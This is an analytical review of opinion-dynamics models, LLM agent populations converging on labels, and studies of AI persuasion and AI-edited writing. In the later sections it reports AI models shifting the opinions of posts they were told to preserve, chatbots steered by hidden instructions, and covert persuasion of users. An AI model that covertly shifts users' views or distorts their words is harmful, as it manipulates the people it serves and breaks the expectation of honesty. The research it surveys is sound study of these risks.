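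Pure copying cannot explain why some committed minorities failed. If participants had only copied their partners, a committed minority of 21%, the largest that failed, would have won over more than 98% of the others within 20 rounds. Centola and colleagues' model assumes that people choose whichever name would have paid best in their recent encounters. With a memory of nine to 13 encounters, it correctly predicted 80% of choices. In this model, the critical mass rises as people remember more encounters, but it stays well below half.

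There were only ten groups, and the participants had a financial reason to conform. A name for a face is also worth having only if others use it, which is not true of most political or moral opinions. Centola and colleagues say themselves that 25% is not a universal value. The experiment is good evidence that people can resist small committed minorities when matching others pays, but weaker evidence about what happens when it doesn't. (Populations of AI agents can have critical masses too.)

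### Attachment to a first opinion

Many people who adopt a new opinion later drift back to their original one, and it takes less to bring them back than it took to move them. The Friedkin–Johnsen formula models this for opinions on a continuous scale. The partisan voter model, which Kitching and colleagues also study, models it for two opinions by giving each agent a permanent preference, so that the agent accepts its preferred opinion more readily than the other.

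Suppose half the population prefers red and half prefers blue. When people meet someone who disagrees, they switch 60% of the time if they prefer the other person's opinion and 40% of the time if they prefer their own. In a large population, the share holding red settles at 50%. A 0.1% copying bias towards red raises that share by only 0.6 percentage points, and the effect of a one-off nudge fades because the people it converted still have their old preferences.

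A nudge that changes the preference itself has a much larger effect. If the share of people who prefer red rises from 50% to 51%, red's long-run share rises to 55%, because the people with the new preference also influence everyone who copies them. Attachment therefore makes settled opinions harder to change but increases the effect of first impressions.

People can also become more reluctant to change their opinion the longer they have held it. Modellers call this ageing, and Starnini and colleagues cite a proof that pure copying with ageing is equivalent to nonlinear copying without it.

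### How well copying describes people

*Is the Voter Model a model for voters?* (Fernández-Gracia et al., 2013), the best-known test of the voter model on people, combined a noisy voter model with census data on where people live and work. Simulated voters copied people in their home county half the time and people in the county where they worked the other half. The model reproduced two patterns in the US presidential elections from 1980 to 2012. The spread of county results around the national result stayed at about 11 percentage points even as the national result changed, and nearby counties voted alike, with the similarity fading slowly with distance.

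The researchers also started the model from the county results of 2000 and ran it forward to 2004. For each county, they divided the predicted deviation from the national average by the actual one. This ratio was between 0.6 and 1.5 for 80% of counties, and between 0.9 and 1.1 for 80% of congressional districts.

It is unclear how much of this success is due to copying. The amount of noise was chosen to match the spread of county results, and the noise stands for everything except copying, including local media and free will. Counties also tend to keep their political leanings, so a forecast of no change from 2000 might have done well too. *A voter model on networks and multivariate beta distribution* (2018) accounts for this persistence by separating lasting local levels from the fluctuations around them.

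Fernández-Gracia and colleagues modelled local differences from the national average vote share and did not try to predict who wins. They left the average itself to future work that would include mass media. A campaign to swing an election tries to move that average, so their results provide little evidence about whether it would succeed.

They did estimate how fast opinion moves, by finding that the model's county results changed at the observed speed when a year contained 2.5 rounds. At that pace, a bias of 0.1% would take about 880 years to raise red from 50% to 90%, compared with 42 years at one copy a week. Among a million evenly split people with no independent judgement, the same bias would give red a 71% chance of a majority after a year, rather than 99.5%. This pace was fitted to the county results, not measured by counting conversations, but it suggests that assuming one effective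 copy a week overstates what a manipulator could achieve.

Vendeville (2025), in *Voter model can accurately predict individual opinions in online populations*, tested the model on individuals instead of counties, using Twitter data from the six months before the 2017 French presidential election. Human annotators had labelled each account as a supporter of one of five parties. Vendeville treated the accounts of parties and other political organisations as committed agents and assumed that ordinary users copied the people they retweeted, in proportion to how often they retweeted them. The model's most likely opinion for each user, calculated without that user's label, matched the label for 92.5% of 15,607 users.

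The calculation uses the backward walks again. A user's predicted party is the one whose accounts a walk from that user is most likely to reach first.

For the 73% of users who had retweeted a political organisation directly, a much simpler method does nearly as well as the voter model. Picking the party they had retweeted most was right 95.1% of the time, compared with 96.2% for the voter model. The voter model is useful mainly for the remaining 27%, whom the simple method cannot classify. The overall figures imply that the voter model was right for a little over 80% of them.

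Even with the retweet network, the model's accuracy doesn't show that retweeting changed anyone's mind. People retweet those they already agree with, so the network would reveal their opinions even if nobody had influenced anybody. Consistent with this, accuracy fell to 84.2% with the follower network and to 64.4% with the mention network. Vendeville notes that users often mention opponents to attack them. The test also covered only the model's long-run averages, not how opinions changed during the campaign.

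Vendeville's networks give some idea of how many committed accounts a political debate can contain. Political organisations made up 8.7% of accounts in the retweet network and up to 12.6% in the others. These figures assume that the organisations never change their opinions. The dataset covers only accounts that posted about politics, so the share in the whole population is surely lower, but the count leaves out ordinary users who will never change their minds.

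### Fitting the data without being the mechanism

Polls have the same problem. *Time scales in the dynamics of political opinions and the voter model* (Meyer and Metzler, 2024) points out that political polls measure opinion over months to years and don't capture individual interactions. They record the share of people who hold an opinion, which goes up and down at random, and voter models with committed agents can describe such a series.

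More than one model can fit the same opinion data. Unprompted switching is equivalent to committed agents on both sides, so a record of red's share over time cannot show whether people sometimes switch on their own or whether some never switch. A campaigner would want to know which, because people who switch on their own can be persuaded and those who never switch can't. Election results don't single out one model either. Starnini and colleagues report that the Sznajd model, which unlike pure copying relies on agreement within a group, has reproduced election results in Brazil.

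Direct observation gives less support to the assumption that people copy one another. In an experiment that Starnini and colleagues describe, people stated their opinions on a continuous scale, saw somebody else's and could then revise their own. They most often kept their opinion, less often compromised, and least often adopted the other person's opinion outright. In surveys, the overall distribution of opinion is very stable from year to year, even though individuals often change their answers. This is what one would expect if independent judgement or stubborn people kept the distribution stable.

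There is decent evidence that people influence one another and that a voter model with noise or stubborn voters can match the resulting statistics. I know of no test here that supports the pure version, and the strongest claims about small influences depend on that version.

### When the fragility holds

A steady bias can carry a large population far from an even split only if few people are stubborn, there is little independent judgement, copying is nearly linear and there is enough time. The table gives the limit on each condition for a bias of 0.1% to turn an even split into 60% for red, assuming the other three hold perfectly.

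| Condition | Limit for a bias of 0.1% |
|---|---|
| Few stubborn people | about 12 on each side per 10,000 others |
| Little independent judgement | one unprompted switch per person in about 800 rounds |
| Near-linear copying | an exponent q of at least 0.9975 |
| Enough time | at least 400 rounds |

If q is above 1.0025, the same bias can no longer overturn a 60% majority for blue. At one copy a week, the limit on independent judgement is 16 years and the limit on time is eight years. At the pace that Fernández-Gracia and colleagues fitted, 400 rounds take 160 years. If the political organisations in Vendeville's retweet network were split evenly between two sides, their number would be about 40 times the first limit. A bias of 1%, ten times as strong, is more serious because it relaxes all the limits roughly tenfold, but even then people would have to be remarkably suggestible.

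A much smaller shift can decide a vote that is already close to a tie. Half a point can be enough, and a bias of 0.1% can produce that shift even when people exercise some independent judgement, provided that they copy each other often enough before the vote and that no shared event moves the electorate by more.

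## What happens in populations of AI agents

Tanaka had copies of GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, settle on a name for the same thing, with "Dog" and "Cat" as the only choices. With eight copies, the winner varied from run to run, but with 800, "Cat" won every time. The biased voter model predicts this kind of change, from outcomes decided by chance to outcomes decided by bias, as the bias s times the population size N rises from well below 1 to well above it.

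Researchers can run a population of AI agents a hundred times from the same starting opinions, which is impossible with an election. Each agent is an instance of a large language model (LLM) with its own memory. These agents don't copy one another in exactly the way voter-model agents do, and the differences affect how fast they agree and how many committed agents it takes to overturn an agreement.

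### The naming game

In a naming game, agents try to agree on a label for something without a leader or a vote. There is no correct label. At each step, two randomly chosen agents interact, and at least one of them learns which label the other used. Each agent receives a prompt that lists the allowed labels and its own most recent interactions.

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, used a version with rewards. Both agents choose a label at the same time, gain 100 points if the labels match and lose 50 if they don't. The prompt tells each agent to maximise its own points and does not mention a wider group. When 24 agents chose among ten letters, one letter became dominant within about 15 rounds of N interactions each for three of the four models tested. Tanaka's version has no points, and influence runs one way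 because only the listener adds the speaker's label to its memory.

Memory is one difference from the voter model. A voter holds a single opinion and replaces it completely, while these agents choose based on their last five, ten or 20 interactions. In Flint Ashery and colleagues' data, Meta's Llama 3.1 at first chose the two labels, the letters Q and M, equally often. After one interaction, an agent repeated its partner's label at least 95% of the time, almost exactly as a voter would. After two interactions with conflicting results, it no longer treated the letters alike. One such history led it to choose M 85% of the time, but when the letters were swapped, it chose Q only 45% of the time.

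The other difference is that the agents amplify majorities. Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Who Is the Influencer?*, describe this with a formula. If a share x of an agent's memory consists of one of two labels, the agent outputs that label with probability

x + w x(1 − x)(2x − 1)

where w is the strength of the amplification. With w = 0, the agent outputs each label as often as its memory contains it. With w = 1, it behaves as if it drew three labels from its memory at random and went with the majority. For Gemma 4, a family of models from Google, the estimates of w run from 2.5 for the smallest model to 3.4 for the largest. When a label fills 60% of its memory, the smallest model therefore outputs it 72% of the time and the largest 77%. In the terms of the last section, this is copying with q above 1, where whichever opinion is ahead tends to grow.

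### One word at a time

Tanaka's model leaves out this amplification. Each agent has a belief, which consists of the probabilities with which it would output each label. A randomly chosen speaker draws a label from its belief, and the listener moves part of the way towards it:

new belief = (1 − α) × old belief + α × label heard

When the listener hears a label, its probability of outputting that label moves toward 1, and its probability of outputting each other label moves toward 0. The adaptation rate α, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the distance that each probability moves. If α is 0.2 and the listener is equally likely to output "Dog" or "Cat", hearing "Dog" raises its probability of outputting "Dog" from 50% to 60%.

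An undecided speaker would have been just as likely to output "Cat", so the population's average belief is a martingale. If agents could transmit their whole beliefs, a population in which every agent was at 50% would stay there. But because the speaker must pick one word, each message moves a listener away from 50% and makes that listener more likely to repeat the word. Tanaka calls the result "memetic drift", by analogy with neutral drift in genetics. Longer messages weaken the drift, because sending m separate draws from the speaker's belief instead of one divides the variance of the message by m.

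With α = 1, the listener replaces its old belief with the label it hears. Once every agent has listened at least once, each holds exactly one label, and the process is the voter model. The probability that a label wins is therefore its average share of the agents' starting beliefs.

The time to consensus follows from the size of the steps. Each message moves the population's average belief by roughly α/N in a random direction. Random steps partly cancel, so t messages move the average by about α√t/N, and consensus takes on the order of N²/α² interactions. With m labels per message, this becomes

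mN²/α² interactions, or mN/α² rounds

The number of rounds therefore grows in proportion to N, as in the voter model. Tanaka derives the formula by assuming that the agents' beliefs stay close together. That assumption cannot hold under pure copying, where disagreement shrinks about twice as fast as the formula implies.

### Why the larger group always chose "Cat"

Tanaka then adds a small bias h to the speaker's choice, which multiplies the odds of one label by e^h. With h = 0.01, the odds rise by about 1%. From an even start, the favoured label wins with a probability of about

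1 / (1 + exp(−mNh/α))

where N is the number of agents, m the number of labels in each message and α the adaptation rate. More agents or longer messages average out the sampling noise, so the bias counts for more. Faster adaptation has the opposite effect, because the push from the bias grows in proportion to α while the variance of the noise grows with α².

With a bias of 1%, an adaptation rate of 0.2 and one label per message, the favoured label wins 60% of the time among eight agents, 73% among 20, 99.3% among 100 and practically always among 800. A preference for "Cat" of this size could explain the GPT-4o runs.

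The formula does not extend to pure copying. This kind of bias affects only the choices of undecided agents, and an agent that holds only "Dog" will output "Dog" whatever happens to the odds. The bias therefore has no effect once every agent has listened. The copying bias in the earlier sections changes how readily agents accept what they hear, so it still matters when every agent is certain.

### How fast AI agents agree

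Tanaka tested the prediction about time to consensus with GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, in populations of two to 32 agents that chose among three meaningless five-letter labels. The number of interactions needed to reach consensus grew roughly as the square of the number of agents. The test was small, with five runs for each model and population size, and the fit excluded runs that had not reached consensus after 30 rounds.

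Minegishi and colleagues found that the number of interactions grew much more slowly than N², rising as N to the power 1.3 to 1.4. Going from three agents to 24 multiplied it by 14 to 19, whereas N² growth would have multiplied it by 64. The larger population took only about twice as many rounds.

The starting conditions probably explain part of the gap. Tanaka's agents began with empty memories, so one label could get ahead only by chance. Minegishi and colleagues mixed three models of different sizes and filled each agent's memory with its own model's label, so the population was unbalanced from the start. Agents that amplify majorities then enlarge any lead. In the q = 2 model of the last section, where agents also favour majorities, the number of rounds grew only with the logarithm of N. Neither team tested this explanation. Flint Ashery and colleagues found that populations of up to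 200 agents needed about as many rounds as smaller ones, which is also evidence against N² growth.

The two growth laws differ greatly for large populations. Going from 24 agents to 10,000 would multiply the number of rounds by about 417 under Tanaka's law, but only by six to 11 under the other law. The argument's first premise, that consensus forms slowly, may therefore be false for AI agents that amplify majorities.

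### When a larger model meets a smaller one

Minegishi and colleagues mainly wanted to know whose label wins when different models share a population. In their two-label contests, 12 copies of a larger model played with 12 copies of a smaller one from the same family. Each copy started with a memory full of its own model's label, and the labels were again meaningless strings. Over 48 runs per pair, the larger model's label won most of the time:

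| Larger model v. smaller model | Runs won by the larger model's label |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 v. GPT-5 mini | 67% |
| Gemma 4 31B v. Gemma 4 E4B | 67% |
| Claude Opus 5 v. Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B v. Qwen 3.5 35B | 83% |

When the researchers mixed three models of similar size from different families, the labels won 39%, 36% and 25% of runs, which is too close to an even split to identify a winner.

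Their explanation is that larger models amplify the majority in their memory more strongly. An agent with a high w keeps outputting its original label while other labels slowly enter its memory. Its partners therefore receive the same label for longer, much as they would from an agent that stayed committed for a while before switching. Longer memories strengthened this effect in some model families. The larger Qwen 2.5 model won 56% of contests when agents remembered six labels and 92% when they remembered 40, but GPT-5's advantage did not grow when memory increased from six labels to 20.

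The estimates of w come from the same runs whose winners they are used to explain, so their agreement with the results is weaker evidence than correctly predicting new runs would be. The contest results are still clear enough to show that a model's label can spread through a mixed population even though the model has no preference for that label and gives no argument for it.

### Biases that appear only in groups

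In Tanaka's model, the bias is present in each agent's choices, and a large population only makes it visible. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, found biases that single agents do not show. They recorded how likely four models were to choose each of two words after every possible history of recent interactions. They then used these probabilities to simulate the rewarded naming game with far larger populations than they could have studied by running the models themselves.

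As the population grew, one word in each pair won more often, until it won every run that reached consensus. The population size at which this happened ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the pair of words. But an agent's first choice did not reliably predict the winner. With "her" and "his", all four models had nearly the same initial tendencies, yet populations of Qwen and Phi agents converged on "her" and populations of GPT-4o and Llama agents on "his". A single Llama agent preferred "straight" to "gay", while groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". These reversals come from how agents respond to mixed histories, as with the letters Q and M.

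Who meets whom can also change which word wins. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, placed the same simulated agents on networks. In 40 of 42 combinations of model and word pair, the same word won most runs on every network. Both exceptions involved GPT-4o. In populations of 100,000, "she" always beat "he" when all agents could meet, but always lost when each agent had only four contacts. A copying bias in the voter model cannot produce this reversal, because within each network all agents have the same number of contacts.

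### Overturning a settled label

Committed agents have more difficulty changing a label that a population already agrees on. Flint Ashery and colleagues let every agent's memory fill up with one label, then introduced agents that always used the other. For most models, they counted a label as overturned if both agents used the new one in nearly all interactions within 30 rounds. The critical mass, or the share of committed agents needed to overturn the label, ranged from 2% (one agent in 48) for Llama 3 to 67% for Llama 2. It was about 25% in human groups that played a similar game.

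These two models have the same number of parameters, about 70 billion, so size alone does not explain the range. It also takes more committed agents to displace the label a population would have chosen from a fresh start than to displace the weaker label. In some Llama 3.1 populations, the weaker label collapsed without any committed agents.

As with the human groups, pure copying cannot explain why some populations hold out: a committed tenth would win over about 95% of the others within 30 rounds. Passaro and colleagues' simulations of 10,000 agents, in which everybody could meet everybody, show how common such resistance is. The table gives the median critical mass over the word pairs:

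| Model | To overturn the weaker label | To overturn the stronger label |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 0.2% | 24% |
| GPT-4o | 10% | 17% |
| Phi-4 | 26% | 29% |
| QwQ | 23% | 44% |

Networks made most of these populations easier to tip, and the position of the committed agents had a large effect. On the most uneven network, the median critical mass was 3% when the committed agents occupied the hubs, 16% when they were placed at random and 35% when they had the fewest contacts. Each interaction in these simulations is between the two agents on a randomly chosen link, so an agent with 55 contacts takes part in over 12 times as many interactions as one with four. The medians combine results from four models and both labels, and those results varied widely. The mean for hubs was 9%, three times the median.

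Committed agents can also have a lasting effect after they leave. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, used a set-up closer to the voter model, without memory or rewards. At each step, one agent learns the current opinions of all the others and chooses between two positions. Let m be the first position's lead, meaning its share minus the other's. In the voter model, the agent would choose the first position with probability (1 + m)/2. The nine language models tested instead followed an S-shaped curve:

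[1 + tanh(β(m + b))] / 2

Here β measures conformity and b measures the models' own bias. With strong conformity, a population can remain stuck on the position its agents are biased against. For example, if β is 2 and b is just under 0.27, an agent in an evenly split population chooses the favoured position 74% of the time. But if a large population starts with nearly everyone on the other position, the share holding that position stays at or above 85%.

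In one experiment, De Marzo and colleagues added 35 stubborn agents to 50 copies of Gemma 3 that had to choose between two positions on gender. The group switched positions and did not switch back after the stubborn agents were gone. When the choice was between renewable energy and fossil fuels, even 225 stubborn agents had no lasting effect. Here, unlike in the voter model, the gain from a temporary campaign either lasts in full or disappears, depending on whether the population passes a tipping point.

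### A result that seems to conflict

Dhayalkar (2026), in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, found that committed agents, which never change their opinion, had little power over the average opinion. The agents assessed factual claims, such as whether humans use only 10% of their brains. Each agent stated how probable it thought a claim was, then revised that credence after seeing another agent's. Dhayalkar measured these revisions in eight models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters, fitted a rule to each model, and used the rules to simulate populations of 10,000 agents for 30 rounds. When 10% of the agents were fixed at a credence of 0.95, they shifted the average by at most 0.15 but often prevented consensus. For one Qwen model, the proportion of runs that reached consensus fell from 91% to 17%.

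Part of the conflict comes from comparing different quantities. The naming-game studies measured the critical mass, while Dhayalkar measured how far a fixed share of committed agents moves the average. In the well-mixed populations in the table above, a committed group well below 10% would typically overturn only Llama's weaker labels. In Flint Ashery and colleagues' experiments, groups below the critical mass also left the population in a mixed state.

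The measure of consensus may also exaggerate how much consensus broke down. Dhayalkar counts a run as consensus if the standard deviation of the credences ends below 0.12, but does not say whether the stubborn agents are included. If they are, a run fails even when the other 90% of agents agree perfectly, if the credence they agree on is below 0.55. The four models with the largest reported falls in consensus are also the four whose populations ended below 0.5 on false claims, as would be expected if the stubborn agents were included. Their inclusion probably does not explain everything, because Llama's consensus rate fell from 100% to zero although its agents remained confident in true claims.

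If agents simply moved halfway towards each figure they saw, stubborn agents making up 10% of the population would close nearly four-fifths of the gap in 30 rounds, raising the other agents' average from 0.5 to about 0.85. The average shifted less among Dhayalkar's agents because each model also tended towards a credence of its own. For the two smallest Qwen models, populations that started with average credences of 0.3 and 0.7 ended at the same level, with high confidence even in false claims. A one-off nudge would have had no lasting effect on those populations either.

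A naming game removes most of this pull by using labels that have no right answer and giving agents little reason to prefer one over another. The remaining difference therefore most likely comes from the task, though the models also differ, since most naming-game results come from larger ones. Nobody has yet run both tasks on the same models.

Dhayalkar's conclusion that networks do not matter has a similar limit. The simulations varied the network and the number of stubborn agents but did not compare hubs with poorly connected positions, the comparison in which Passaro and colleagues found the largest effect. The wording of messages did matter. When only the phrasing changed, the final average credence for one Qwen model ranged from 0.30 with assertive messages to 0.61 with hedged ones. This small change to every message had a larger effect than making a tenth of the agents stubborn.

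### From AI agents to people

Flint Ashery and colleagues do not treat their agents as stand-ins for people. The human critical mass falls within the range for AI agents, but that range is so wide that almost any human result would fall within it. These experiments therefore cannot be used to estimate how many committed people it takes to change a human convention, or how strong a bias must be to swing an election.

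Populations of AI agents also differ from human ones in ways that make small influences more effective. Most of the experiments use copies of a single model, so every agent has the same bias and the effects add up, whereas people's biases differ and partly cancel. Agents in a naming game start with empty memories or a few meaningless labels, while people have long-held opinions and hear about the issue from other sources. The factual claims in Dhayalkar's study come closest to the human case because the models already have information about them, and committed agents moved the average least on those claims.

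Software agents can also interact far more often than people, so a bias that acts too slowly to matter in a human population could bring the agents to consensus before anyone checks.

Tanaka's experiments give some support to the general mechanism, which doesn't depend on language models. It requires only that agents express uncertain beliefs through definite choices and learn from one another's choices, as people also do. Estimating how strongly people do this, and how much their other habits dampen the effect, requires data on people.

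## What happens when people exchange opinions through AI

An AI assistant acts like a one-off nudge when it persuades someone in a single conversation, and like a committed agent when it keeps giving many users the same answer. When it changes what people write before others read it, it usually acts like a copying bias. An assistant's effect depends heavily on the setting. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) found that one openly persuasive chat moved support for a policy by 21 percentage points, while eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved it by about one point.

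### Three roles for an assistant

An assistant that changes 100 users' minds once and never returns to the subject has the same effect as anyone else who converts 100 people. It has far more influence if people keep consulting it. Suppose that in a fraction c of updates people take their opinion from the assistant instead of from one another, and that it always answers "red". Copying among people leaves red's expected share, x, unchanged, so each round adds

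c(1 − x)

This is the formula for committed agents, with c in place of Z/N. If c is 1% and each person copies once a week, each person adopts the assistant's answer about once in two years. Under pure copying, this raises red's expected share from 50% to 70% within a year. In a population of a million, the assistant has the same effect as 10,000 committed people. If 100,000 people on each side never change their minds, the same assistant raises red's long-run share only to about 52.4%.

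Suppose a share x of agents are red, and an AI tool rewrites a fraction e of blue messages so thoroughly that readers take them as red. A blue agent then hears red with probability x + e(1 − x), and a red agent hears blue with probability (1 − e)(1 − x). Multiplying each probability by the share of agents it applies to, then subtracting the second product from the first, gives red a net gain of e(1 − x) per round. The tool therefore works like a committed agent and could turn even a wholly blue population red.

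If it only weakens those messages, so that readers ignore them, red gains e x(1 − x) per round. This is a copying bias with s = e, and it can't bring back an opinion that nobody holds. With e at one in a thousand, red's share grows from 50% to 90% in about 1,600 rounds if the tool reverses messages and about 2,200 if it weakens them. Most users would notice if a tool reversed their messages, so weakening is the more realistic case.

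### One model, many users

OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (September 2026). Google's Gemini app has passed a billion monthly users, according to PPC Land's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn, Alphabet says* (October 2026). When so many people consult the same few models, any bias in the models' answers reaches all those people.

Suppose that a million people each get advice that makes them one percentage point more or less likely to support red. If the advice comes from a million different friends whose leanings are independent, the effects nearly cancel, and the number of red supporters typically changes by about ten. If it all comes from one model that leans towards red, the number rises by 10,000. Converting a few scattered people is different because it directly changes only a few opinions, and nothing keeps pushing after the conversion.

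In *Beyond the Monolithic Interface*, Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues (2026) worry for this reason about chatbots that speak to hundreds of millions of people in a single voice. They suggest showing users several contrasting personas at once.

But the same model doesn't give everyone the same answer. In CITP's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), 160 US users asked ChatGPT identical election questions from their own accounts, with its memory of earlier conversations switched on and off. According to the title, the answer depends on who is asking. An assistant that tends to agree with its users pushes red supporters towards red and blue supporters towards blue. This may harden both camps, but the effects largely cancel in the average. Only the part of the bias that is the same for all users acts like a copying bias across the whole population.

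### What writing tools do to opinions

*AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models change the opinions in texts they edit. Nine models from five families edited human-written texts on 13 contested topics, including abortion, gun control and nuclear energy. The models either turned an argument into a social media post or improved an existing post, under instructions to preserve the writer's voice and meaning. A set of text classifiers scored each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour), and bias was the edited text's score minus the original's.

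Despite the instructions, models from all five families introduced directional biases that were largely similar across families. For example, they tended to make posts more favourable to gun control and less favourable to atheism. When Google's Gemma 3 improved posts from Twitter, it shifted them towards "in favour" on every topic except atheism. Those topics included both Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, so the bias looks more like a general pull towards positive wording than a partisan preference.

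A model's stated opinion is a poor predictor of how it will edit posts. The correlation between stated opinions and edits was 0.41, and the models expressed a positive opinion of atheism but edited posts about it in a negative direction.

The classifiers might partly be reacting to how polished the writing is instead of the opinion it expresses. To test this, Tsirtsis and colleagues added ideological viewpoints to the models' instructions. The biases moved as expected, with more conservative viewpoints weakening and eventually reversing the bias in favour of abortion. This is decent evidence that the scores reflect political content. The result also means that whoever writes a platform's instructions can choose the direction of the bias.

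Human readers also perceive people differently when they write with AI. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), people in the UK wrote political paragraphs with and without help from Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT. Readers who didn't know which paragraphs were AI-assisted rated the writers of those paragraphs as 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident, on scales from 0 to 100. The effects were in the same direction for all three models.

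The writers could have corrected this, but they edited only 23% of the AI paragraphs, and 63% of the time they preferred the AI version to their own. Telling the model to preserve the writer's stance didn't significantly reduce the exaggeration. Generating several drafts and choosing the one closest to the writer's stance cut it by more than half, though writers liked the results less.

Röttger and colleagues also had 7,996 people read such paragraphs. The AI-assisted ones moved readers' opinions 1.41 points further than the human-written ones did, and nearly all of this difference came from paragraphs the AI had distorted heavily.

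An AI tool can exaggerate opinions without favouring either side. If red and blue writers use the tool equally often and it makes both equally more persuasive, people switch more readily in both directions and neither opinion gains. A copying bias appears if one side uses the tool more or gets more help from it.

Biased writing suggestions from AI can also shift the writer's own attitudes, often without the writer noticing, according to experiments reported in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026).

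### The AI as an unseen neighbour

What happens when such edits pass through a whole network? Tsirtsis and colleagues answer with the Friedkin–Johnsen model, in which an opinion is a number between 0 and 1 and people never entirely give up their original view. A person's opinion in the next round is

L × (original opinion) + (1 − L) × (average opinion perceived around them)

where L is the person's stubbornness. An AI filter changes each opinion x before others perceive it. In the simplest version, they perceive

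m x + (1 − m)ν

Here m is how much of the original opinion the AI keeps, and ν is its neutral point, the one opinion it leaves unchanged. In the combined formula, each person gives a weight of (1 − L)m to other people's opinions and (1 − L)(1 − m) to ν. The AI therefore acts as an unseen neighbour of every person, with an opinion fixed at ν.

The effect on the population's average opinion, a, is easy to work out if everyone is equally stubborn and has as much total influence on others as others have on them. Without the AI, the average stays at its original value, a₀. With it, the average settles where

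a = L a₀ + (1 − L)[m a + (1 − m)ν]

Solving for the shift gives

a − a₀ = (1 − L) / [L + (1 − L)(1 − m)] × (1 − m)(ν − a₀)

The last part, (1 − m)(ν − a₀), is the one-off bias, or how far the AI would move the average if it edited everyone's original opinion once. The fraction in front is the amplification factor, which is 0.7/0.37, or about 1.9, for L = 0.3 and m = 0.9.

If the average opinion is 50%, the AI's neutral point is 70%, and m = 0.9, the one-off bias is two points. People give 70% weight to what they perceive, so the average rises by 1.4 points in the first round. Each later rise is 63% of the one before, because the AI passes on 90% of any rise and people take up 70% of that. The average rises by 3.8 points in total, with 90% of the rise in the first five rounds.

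The result depends strongly on stubbornness:

| Stubbornness L | Amplification factor | Final average opinion |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 70% |
| 0.1 | 4.7 | 59.5% |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 53.8% |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 51.8% |
| 0.7 | 0.4 | 50.8% |

With L above about 0.47, the network reduces the bias instead of amplifying it.

Tsirtsis and colleagues also simulated the process on a network of about 80,000 Twitter users, with filters estimated from Gemma's actual edits. When 60% of users let the AI edit their posts, average opinion on abortion shifted by up to 8.9 times the one-off bias across a range of assumptions. The simple formula can give a factor of 8.9 only if L is about 0.1 or less, which means people keep very little of their original view.

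This model behaves quite differently from the basic voter model, where a slight bias can lead a whole population to adopt the favored opinion. Here, the average can never pass the AI's neutral point, and it stops short of that point if people are at all stubborn. The shift takes a few rounds instead of thousands, and its final size doesn't depend on the size of the population. If the platform removes the tool, people's original opinions pull the average back to where it was. LinkedIn withdrew its post-improvement feature in 2026, after more than two years.

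The model's weak point is its assumption about how readers respond. The researchers measured how language models edit text and audited the explanations that xAI's Grok adds to posts on X, but they didn't measure how much readers' opinions changed afterwards. The value of L is therefore a guess, and the amplification factor is only as reliable as that guess.

### When a model is told to persuade

Most trials on people explicitly instruct the model to change participants' minds. The UK AI Security Institute's *How do AI models persuade?* describes the largest, in which Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (*Science*, 2025) tested 19 models on more than 700 political issues with over 76,000 participants. British adults rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, chatted with a model for two to ten turns, and rated it again. A control group had no persuasive conversation. Smithsonian Magazine's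 *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs* reports that, of the prompting strategies tested, asking the model for many facts worked best, moving opinion by nearly 11 points on average.

People are harder to persuade about candidates than about policies, at least in the United States. 404 Media's *Scientists Are Increasingly Worried AI Will Sway Elections* describes a study by Lin and colleagues (*Nature*, 2025), in which 2,306 Americans talked to a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 election. The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris, and the pro-Trump one moved likely Harris voters 1.51 points towards Trump. Among 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, many shifts were as large as ten points. David Rand, one of the researchers, suggests that Americans had already heard most of the arguments. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping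 Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that the chats lasted about six minutes and calls the effects durable.

Later evidence shows less durable effects. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders, including world-champion debaters. The models moved opinion about 13 points more than a chat about a non-political subject did, and the debaters moved it about eight points more. When the researchers contacted participants again, after a median of five to ten months, both effects had faded substantially.

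AI can influence what people do as well as what they say they think. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) describes experiments with 14,779 British adults, in which conversations with AI had sizable effects on political behaviour such as signing real petitions.

A model can also influence people without arguing openly. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024), 299 Americans asked a chatbot about unfamiliar policies and discussed with it how to divide a city budget. Some used a neutral version, and others used one with hidden instructions to be liberal or conservative. Opinions generally moved towards the chatbot's bias, even among supporters of the other party, and participants who recognised the bias were influenced no less.

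### When people use a model normally

An assistant without such instructions still changes opinions, though not necessarily for the worse. In Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx's *DeliberationBench* (2026), 4,088 Americans each chatted with one of six models. Three-quarters discussed a policy topic with a model told only to act as a discussion partner, while the control group talked about travel. The policy topics covered 65 proposals.

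About 44% of those who discussed policy said the conversation had changed their views. Individual answers moved by an average of 0.94 points on a 0–10 scale for US political issues and 1.30 for questions about AI chatbots. These averages ignore direction, so two people who shift one point in opposite directions count as an average change of one point. The averages are therefore weak evidence of how far a whole population would move. They also include the ordinary variation that occurs when people answer the same question twice.

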